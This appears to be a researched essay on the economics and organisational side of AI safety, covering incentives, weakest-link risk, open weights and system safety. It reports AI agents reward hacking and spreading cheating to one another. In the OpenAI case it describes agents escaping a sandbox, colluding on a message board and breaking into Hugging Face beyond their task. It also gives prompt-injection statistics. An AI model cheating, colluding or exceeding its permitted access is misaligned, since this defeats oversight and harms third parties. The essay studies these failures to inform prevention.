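Whether the agencies also invest too much by a broader standard depends on how fiercely they compete. Tsoy's second benchmark, "market welfare", adds the benefit that customers get from buying the product to the industry's profits. Putting five agencies and $\beta = 1$ into the formulas gives these results for the total level of safety training each agency aims for:

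| Compared with the best level for | Moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) | Very similar products (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry profit | 53% too high | 91% too high |
| Market welfare | 3% too low | 9% too high |

With only two agencies, the level is never too high for market welfare, however similar their products are.

The provider has a different problem. It profits from safety only by charging higher fees, and it has to share the gain with each agency it bargains with. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription, has half the bargaining power, and $\rho$ is 0.5. As long as the agencies still add training of their own, the provider does only about a quarter of the training that would be best by either benchmark. The agencies would gladly pay it to do more if they could act together, but each negotiates alone, so the payment never happens. Tsoy identifies this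 as a collective action problem. (A provider with strong bargaining power and fiercely competing customers can also end up investing too much, once it does so much training that the agencies add none.)

The provider's underinvestment often doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because each agency tops up the training to the same total however much the provider does. It does make them more expensive, because five agencies each pay for work the provider could have done once. The chatbots end up less safe only if the provider should have gone beyond the level the agencies aim for.

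Because the agencies top up the provider's safety work, a modest regulatory minimum for the provider leaves safety unchanged. The provider does more and the agencies do less, although the industry saves money. A stricter minimum raises safety, as does a minimum for the finished chatbots if it is above the level the agencies would reach anyway. If either rule is too strict, the agencies may abandon the model or the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents also increase safety investment but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at the public's expense. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on to the agencies.

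Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. Its main benchmarks also leave out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so "too much" safety means too much for profits and for what customers gain from the purchase. An appendix adds this harm, which can raise or lower the ideal level of investment. It can lower it because safety training makes the product cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of it and there are more opportunities for accidents. The agencies invest as much as they do because accidents cost them money. They are like the invented company if it had to bear nearly all of the \$500 billion itself.

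### What buyers notice

Companies bear some of the cost of unsafe products, because customers can go elsewhere. Askell and colleagues set out the standard economic argument that if buyers and companies both know how safe a product is, and the harm falls on the buyers, the market can deliver about the right amount of safety. Some AI faults come close to meeting these conditions. If a model is unreliable, the customer soon finds out and complains. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a critical essay on LessWrong, gives the example of an AI company's chief executive promising on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive the same day. Once one company solves such a problem, its competitors are under pressure to solve it too.

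Buyers are worse at noticing faults that make a product pleasant to use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so a customer comparing scores would see no reason to avoid them. Some effects may be unclear even to the company that makes the model. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning, in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood".

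Even a well-informed buyer may not mind harm that falls on somebody else. Askell and colleagues mention software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend before trial. If the software is biased, the defendant suffers, but the court is the customer. Similarly, a safeguard against fake sexual images makes a product worse for the customer who wants to create them.

Research on pollution suggests that companies' concern for their reputation does little to protect outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. They should have lost more if customers and business partners had also turned away from them, so the result suggests that legal penalties accounted for most of the loss. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in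 *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed this result. When they repeated the analysis with newer data, they found smaller losses and still no significant reputational penalty on average.

Reputation may matter more to AI companies than to the average polluter, because they compete for a small number of researchers who can choose where to work. But the studies give reason to doubt that customers will punish a company for harming other people.

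### The Race to the Top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks market pressure can do much more for safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that when a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and benefits from being known for it, its competitors copy the practice so as not to lose out. Published safety techniques can spread in the same way. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

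Amodei's main evidence is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

In the invented example, this would mean that the safety measure brought the company some extra revenue or better staff. Those benefits would have to be worth another \$0.9 billion before the measure paid for itself. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger for practices that are cheap, or that recruits and customers can easily see, than for an expensive precaution that nobody outside the company would notice.

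Some independent evidence supports the idea that people reward a company for its principles. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. But a few days of downloads after a public dispute don't show that customers would pay for careful testing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. He described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. His case supports Amodei's account of why people join, but it also suggests that a company can attract people with its reputation for safety and still struggle to do the work they came for.

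The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but suspects it may give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about safety practices, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to say they admire its practices. His larger objection is that even Anthropic's own standards are far from adequate, and that by racing to the front it encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges part of this, saying that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, though he admits to many mistakes.

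Amodei's list of people who reward responsible practices leaves out investors, who may discourage such practices. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic also warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. A good reputation is therefore only partial protection. A careful company would suffer for a careless competitor's accident, and the competitor would bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, leaving the rest as an externality for other companies to bear.

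### Do safety practices spread?

The best evidence that they do is the spread of safety frameworks, which describe how companies will manage the risks of more capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

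It is harder to tell how much the companies' behaviour changed. In its first framework, Anthropic promised that before it reached the next safety level, it would define the one after that. Obsolete reported that by the time Anthropic released a model under the stricter level in May 2025, it had dropped that promise and defined the following level in less detail than it had first said it would. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on whether the safety measures that companies share work in the long run.

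A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to having them in autumn 2026, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Such quick copying of a fairly demanding practice fits Amodei's theory well. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

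Competition is also not the only reason safety practices spread. By 2025 a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of the safety frameworks into legal requirements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an agreement on internal controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed with the President of the United States in September 2026. Companies may copy a rival's practice to attract recruits, please a government or head off a stricter law, and it is hard to tell these motives apart from outside.

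Competition also spreads safety practices slowly. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. It accepts that competition can push companies to be safer, but argues that making sure nobody acts unsafely would take regulation. Amodei also calls for regulation in the essay in which he defends the Race to the Top, asking for laws that require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer.

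## Why the least careful developer can decide the outcome

Even if most AI companies adopt good practices, some will do so late or not at all. This matters more if one careless developer can harm everybody than if it can harm only its own customers.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the theory in 1983 using the example of an imaginary island. Each resident owns a slice of the coast and builds a sea wall along it. If the sea gets over any wall, it floods the whole island, so the lowest wall determines how safe everybody is. Hirshleifer called this protection a weakest-link public good. He contrasted it with a best-shot good, where only the greatest single effort counts, as when several defense batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit saves everyone.

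AI safety has features of both best-shot and weakest-link goods. Finding a safe method is close to a best-shot good, because everyone can use the best method anybody finds, as long as the finder shares it. Adoption is closer to a weakest-link good, because excellent research by one developer doesn't prevent harm from another that fails to apply it.

Hirshleifer's islanders have little reason to free-ride, since a resident who builds the lowest wall gets flooded too. But nobody gains from building higher than the lowest wall, so each wants to match the others, as in the assurance game. If one resident can't afford a proper wall or doesn't mind flooding, the rest may do better to pay for that resident's wall than to raise their own.

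### What one careless developer adds

Suppose ten developers work independently, and each has some probability $p_i$ of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{10}).$$

| Each developer's risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| All ten at 1% | 9.6% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 20% | 27% |
| Nine at 0%, one at 20% | 20% |

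Suppose nine developers each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, a tenth has a 20% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then about 27%. Eliminating the risk from all nine careful developers would reduce the total to 20%, while bringing the tenth down to 1% would reduce it to 9.6% without any change by the others.

The careful developers' risks still count, so this case differs slightly from Hirshleifer's island. Taking one percentage point off the careless developer's risk lowers the total by 0.91 points, compared with 0.74 for a careful developer. The careless developer matters so much mainly because it has 20 points to remove, while the others have one each. Its points are probably also easier to remove, since it hasn't yet taken the precautions the other nine have.

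The sum assumes that the ten risks are independent. If all the developers relied on the same flawed training method, they might all fail together or not at all, and the combined risk from ten developers at 1% each could be as low as 1%. One developer at 20% would then exceed the others' combined risk by even more.

These calculations apply to AI only when one developer can cause the disaster alone, the damage reaches people who had no part in it, and nobody else can stop it. A chatbot that gives bad travel advice doesn't meet these conditions. A model that helps somebody make a contagious pathogen might, and so might an AI that escapes its developer's control and copies itself across the internet. A careless company far behind the frontier may be harmless for now because its models can't do enough damage. As dangerous capabilities become cheaper to build, more developers will be able to cause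 such a disaster. If 100 developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

### When everyone means well

One party can cause trouble for the rest without being careless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a group in which everyone cares only about the common good and any one member can take a step that affects everybody. They showed that if each member follows their own judgment, the group takes the step more often than it should.

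Say that five laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery. Publishing it would do harm, but each laboratory has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking that it would do good. All five must get it right to keep the discovery secret, so the chance that somebody publishes is

$$1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%.$$

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong compares this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the laboratory that publishes is the one most optimistic about publishing. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, lists cases of the same problem outside AI, including leaks about weapons technology and the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

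Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. The forum's summary suggests that a group could talk before anyone acts, adopt a procedure for deciding together, or expect its members to defer to one another. Which procedure the group picks matters a lot. Here is what happens with five members who each judge wrongly 10% of the time:

| Who can authorise publication | Harmful discovery gets out | Useful discovery stays secret |
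|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Only all five together | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one member's mistake can then block a good project. A majority vote makes both errors less likely, since three of the five members would have to make the same mistake at once. It does worse if all five rely on the same bad information, and it only works if the losing side obeys. Rival AI companies in different countries have no such vote and nobody to enforce the result.

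*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the curse mostly affects people who forget that they can be wrong. The same example supports this point. A laboratory's decision changes the outcome only if the other four hold back. Suppose it initially considered harm and benefit equally likely, and then learns that the other four, which are equally reliable, have judged publication harmful. Even if its own judgment favours publishing, the odds are now 729 to 1 that publishing would do harm, so it should hold back without needing to be forced.

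To reason that way, a developer needs some humility and a good idea of why the others are holding back. They may not have considered the question, or they may be waiting for commercial reasons. The developer may also believe that it understands its model better than anyone else does, and it may well be right. More importantly, it stands to make money from a release. The theory assumes that everyone is purely altruistic, so it leaves out the profit motive, which is one of the strongest reasons for a company to persuade itself that a release is safe.

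A rule that let any AI company block publication would also be a serious danger, because it could suppress a useful safety technique or evidence of a fault in a rival's product. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that society benefits on the whole from people who act without its consent, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The case for a veto is strongest where a mistaken release can't be undone, because a group can reconsider a decision to wait. Delay has drawbacks too, so this doesn't justify vetoing every release.

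### How uneven safety is today

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which allows a rough comparison of how AI models from different companies behave. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in a task's scoring to get a good score without really doing the task.

Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. The worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of its runs. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. (An open-weight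 model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.)

The worst cheating rate is nearly 80 times the best, and differences in capability don't seem to explain the gap. In July 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. They attributed cheating to the techniques developers use in training and alignment, CyberScoop reported. So at least some companies have apparently found ways to make cheating rare, while others are selling models without them. We can't tell from the tracker whether the other companies don't know how, don't want to pay for it, or have put their effort elsewhere.

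The ranking also changes with the hazard. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's models resisted this attack best, but Google also made the model that cheated most. A company can be careful about one danger and lax about another, so the "least careful developer" may differ from one danger to the next.

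These percentages can't be used in the disaster calculations above, because a run in which an agent cheats is far less serious than a catastrophe. The damage often falls on the customer, who can switch to another product. It reaches other people when the cheating involves breaking into an unrelated computer system, a behaviour the UK researchers included in their definition.

Even the best score is some cause for concern. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for "very close to 0%", because agents get many opportunities to cheat in a day. If an agent cheats independently at each opportunity with a probability of 0.8%, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

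### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and fix a fault for everyone at once. When it publishes the weights, it gives up most of that control. People can keep the old version after a safer one comes out, and they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Safe use then depends on everyone who runs the model as well as on the developer. One company can also decide to publish on everybody's behalf and can't reverse that decision, much like the laboratories in the unilateralist's curse.

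Businesses have good reasons to want these models anyway. In November 2026, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that American companies across the economy were widely using Chinese open-weight models. It attributed the models' success to low cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) highlights the report's finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a piece of text, often part of a word). It also notes that in August, 60% of the American requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's traffic may not represent the whole market, and it leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines.

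Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered it "limited flexibility", and Anysphere built a coding model for its product Cursor on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both companies could make these choices without being reckless, because a buyer that saves a lot of money has little reason to consider how its purchase affects the country's dependence on a foreign supplier, or what else the supplier's models can be used for.

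The committees compare the situation to Chinese telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about it in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees expect removing Chinese AI models later would likewise take years and cost billions. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

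The report is less convincing about the models themselves. It warns that they may have faults that ordinary evaluations would miss, which Uren calls "a bit handwavy" because the same is true of any AI system. DoorDash, another of the companies in the investigation, told the committees that it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted. A customer that does this can use a doubtful model fairly safely. This scepticism seems right about the customer's own security, but it doesn't address what somebody else might do with the same downloaded model.

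Much of the case for openness is that it lets more people use and examine powerful AI. With open weights, a small company can adapt a model and keep its data in-house, and independent researchers can study the model without asking permission. Openness also makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology, which addresses Krueger's worry about concentrated power. The House committees accept part of this case. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contracts, but they also recommend a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared facilities for evaluation.

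Better open models could improve safety among customers who want it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says that a business hosting a model itself needs to know that the model has reasonable alignment built in. But being American doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, as Nvidia's result on prompt injection shows. And a safer model at the same price wouldn't remove the less safe ones from circulation, so someone who wants a model for a crime could still use whichever version has the weakest safeguards.

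### How criminals use cheap models

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that most groups behind cyber threats would use or repurpose commercial and open-source AI models. By November 2026 it was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI.

According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combine a model with software that directs AI agents to probe a computer system. Security testers originally developed such software to find weaknesses before criminals could. The best-known example, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The security company Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running such software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, though that figure doesn't show how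 many belong to criminals.

The NCSC largely attributes the fall in attackers' costs to the wide availability of this software and of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies run on their own servers, so keeping weights private doesn't keep every criminal out. But the company still has a chance to notice the misuse and close the account, which nobody has with an open model.

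This is good evidence that cheap AI makes existing crimes easier, but weaker evidence that one careless release can cause a disaster. The NCSC says the attackers aren't exploiting any new weaknesses, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

### When careful actors can protect everyone

In cybersecurity, people can often add a second defence behind the weakest one, whereas nobody on Hirshleifer's island can build a second wall behind the lowest. Suppose a defence has a 90% chance of stopping each would-be disaster in the earlier example, independently of the others. The total risk from nine developers at 1% and one at 20% then falls from 27% to 2.9%. Making the careless developer as careful as the others would only lower it to 9.6%, and the defence doesn't need that developer's cooperation.

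Careful developers can contribute to such a defence, especially if their models are ahead of the ones that attackers use. A leading model can find flaws in widely used software, and its developer can help get them fixed before a cheaper model finds them. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes DROMOS, a British government project that uses frontier AI to search government code and that found hundreds of potential problems in its pilot. The NCSC is also helping to build Cyber Shield, a national automated defence system, over five years.

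Five years is a long time if capable open models are only months behind the frontier. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The agency also warns of a widening gap between organisations that use AI to defend themselves and those with weak security. The weakest link may then be a badly protected hospital or supplier instead of a careless AI developer. The damage often stays mostly with the organisation that neglected its security, but the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover also disrupted the wider economy.

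Defence helps least where there is no time to respond or where one failure is enough to cause lasting harm. A bank can restore its files from a backup after an attack, but a vaccine that arrives months into a pandemic can't help the people who have already died. Nobody knows whether careful developers could contain a rival's AI that had escaped control and was more capable than their own. Gray Swan found in tests that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which gives some reason to worry about the biological case.

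## What machine-learning expertise does not cover

Gray Swan's tracker measures how a model behaves in a test. The harm a model does once deployed also depends on who uses it, what it can access, and whether its operators respond when something looks wrong. Safety engineers and social scientists were studying problems like these long before language models existed.

### One email, two uses

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email reminding an employee that a project is due tomorrow and that the details are attached. The sender may be a manager, or a criminal whose attachment steals passwords. The text is the same in both cases, and the model never sees the attachment.

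In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use phishing emails to argue that most questions about safety can't be answered until somebody specifies the setting. The only way to ensure that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could create disinformation by having it summarise true news stories and then adding misleading context.

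A better filter doesn't solve this. Suppose a million people ask for such an email and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would stop 90 criminals and about 10,000 honest users. Better training can improve those rates, but it can't supply information that isn't in the request.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email scanners, lists of dangerous links and reviews of suspicious accounts. An account is easier to judge than a single request because the reviewer can look at hundreds of requests together and sometimes at the attack they led to. They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses. A company has a reason not to look very hard, because if it finds that its model is good at helping hackers, it may have no way to fix the problem and would have to admit releasing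 the model anyway.

The essay is mainly about misuse, despite its broader title, and its authors think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to produce them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, takes a fairly similar position. It says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between the two.

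Some of the essay's examples are also dated. In 2024 a model usually received only what the user typed. An AI agent can now open an attachment or visit a web page, so it may have context that earlier models lacked. But a criminal can still withhold that context, or split a task so that no single request looks suspicious.

In their 2023 paper *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues applied the point about context to testing by proposing three layers of evaluation. ("Sociotechnical" means treating the technology and the people around it as one system.) For misinformation, a capability test would measure how often a model produces false statements, a human interaction study would test whether people believe them, and a systemic impact study would look for effects on what the wider public knows or trusts. They surveyed existing evaluations and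 found that most stopped at the first layer, which is also the easiest because a researcher can run a capability test in an afternoon without recruiting participants.

### The software that worked as specified

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, a program that could push the plane's nose down automatically. According to *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, a paper from a British association of safety engineers, the program met its requirements exactly. But under those requirements, if a sensor failed, the program was supposed to push the nose down as far as it could. Because this mistake was in the specification, testing the program against the specification would not have revealed it.

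An article in Communications of the ACM explains that Boeing added MCAS after putting larger engines on an older design, while facing intense competition from Airbus. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for the new system. The company told regulators that the system had already worked well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell the pilots about it. Congressional investigators blamed the crashes on failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and serious errors by government overseers, according to Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

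The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has spent decades studying accidents of this kind. Her field is system safety, which *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) describes, quoting a definition, as the management of hazards through "analysis, design and management procedures". The field treats safety as an emergent property, meaning it depends on how the parts of a system interact. A plane can crash even when every part does its job, and the parts include pilots, managers and regulators.

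Lopes Rose's 2024 thesis, *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, which Leveson supervised, examined why the industry's standard safety assessments hadn't caught the problem. It found that they gave assessors little help in identifying their own assumptions and took too little account of how people would respond. They also dealt poorly with accidents in which nothing breaks and with circular causes, such as a pilot reacting to a program that is reacting to the pilot.

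The article in Communications of the ACM blames people at Boeing for putting profits first, or for not speaking up loudly enough when they knew something was wrong, rather than blaming the complexity of a new technology. Kroll and colleagues prefer to assume that people in an organisation usually mean well and do their best with the information they have. Both explanations probably apply to Boeing, but they call for different remedies, since better hazard analysis won't do much about a manager who already knows about a hazard and hides it.

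Kroll and colleagues think AI companies are repeating the mistake when they treat a good benchmark score as evidence of safety. A good score is necessary, but it describes one component and can't show what happens when hurried staff use that component alongside other software, under pressure to meet a sales target. They also reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, arguing that it distracts from lessons other industries learned long ago. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports their view of organisations, but it also involved a system that looked for ways around its restrictions, which Boeing's MCAS did not do.

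### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

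METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, though here it ran without some of its usual safeguards.

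Much of the trouble began with impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had cheated to get the answers they needed to submit, but had read that the scoring system would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents gained nothing.

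Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, while others carried on. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

Several of the causes are problems for machine-learning and security researchers. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and probing the systems around them. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work in teams also taught them to collaborate where they weren't supposed to. The software meant to contain them also had flaws nobody knew about.

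The organisational causes are easier to see in order. These dates come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary:

| 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the outage in July still didn't know about the message board |
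| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found an intruder's changes to an internal service | They repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
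| 19–20 July | Another alert reached OpenAI's security team | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the break-in |

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding hazards, is useful here. An analyst lists the outcomes to avoid, then maps who controls what and what information comes back to them. For each important command, the analyst checks whether harm could result if nobody gives it, or if somebody gives it when they shouldn't, too late, or for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out how each of those failures could happen.

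On 27 June, nobody ordered the test to stop. Another team had seen related behaviour a month earlier, and knowing this might have made the alert look more serious, but OpenAI had no clear rule for sharing such observations. On 7 July, somebody ordered the test to restart after responders had fixed the faults they knew about, but before the leaders in charge understood that agents were working together. This can happen without anyone being careless, because the incident involved both a broken service, which a security team naturally looks for, and strange behaviour by a model, which an alignment team looks for.

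OpenAI also had protections that it wasn't using. It estimates that the instructions and software it gives paying customers can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems in this test. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI had a good reason to switch some safeguards off, since an evaluation can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. That doesn't explain the missing monitors, which can run without interfering. So even a single company can fail to adopt a safe method that it owns, despite having every reason to avoid the accident.

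OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate in August, after studying the incident, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse. The evidence about the company's safeguards, response and planned fixes comes from OpenAI itself, because METR's investigation did not cover them. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of its material because there was so much of it, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it about the agents, some of which were copies of the model.

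### When one agent sees another cheat

OpenAI found that agents had adopted goals from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a milder version of this under controlled conditions. Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents were told to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to satisfy a test, so an agent that made the faulty test pass was cheating.

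When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which listed what teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer that tested this model one copy at a time would not have seen this effect.

Those two figures overstate the effect of the teammate's example, because the team instructions also explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 44% of them cheated. Without it, only 6% of team agents cheated when the shared file was empty. In a later experiment with the same model, an accepted cheat in the file still raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

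It is also unclear how much of the effect is social. Of 84 agents, 72 copied the cheat when the file presented it as their own earlier attempt, and all 84 copied it when the file presented it as a teammate's. An example shows an agent how to cheat as well as suggesting that cheating is allowed. This uncertainty hardly matters for deciding how to test models, because an agent working alone would never have come across the example.

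Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked well if they came before the system had marked the cheat as accepted. After these early warnings, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came later.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents had posted warnings. Then the agents moved on to a second problem, and all 3,055 of them followed the rule. The cheating spread quickly but didn't last, at least in this setting. (It lasted better within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a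 new problem, against 32% of those that hadn't.)

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Other models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This shouldn't be read as a ranking of companies, since Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

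These results help with the disagreement over Narayanan and Kapoor's essay because cheating depended on both the model and its setting. A model that rarely cheated in one setting nearly always cheated in another, and when two models were in the same setting, one nearly always cheated while the other never did. A developer therefore has to test both the model and the setting, but can't test every setting its customers will use the model in.

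### Questions about human judges

Training a model to do what people want usually involves people judging its work. That becomes difficult when the work is better than what they could do themselves. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Debate can work only if exposing a lie is easier than getting away with one, which depends on the judge as much as on the AI.

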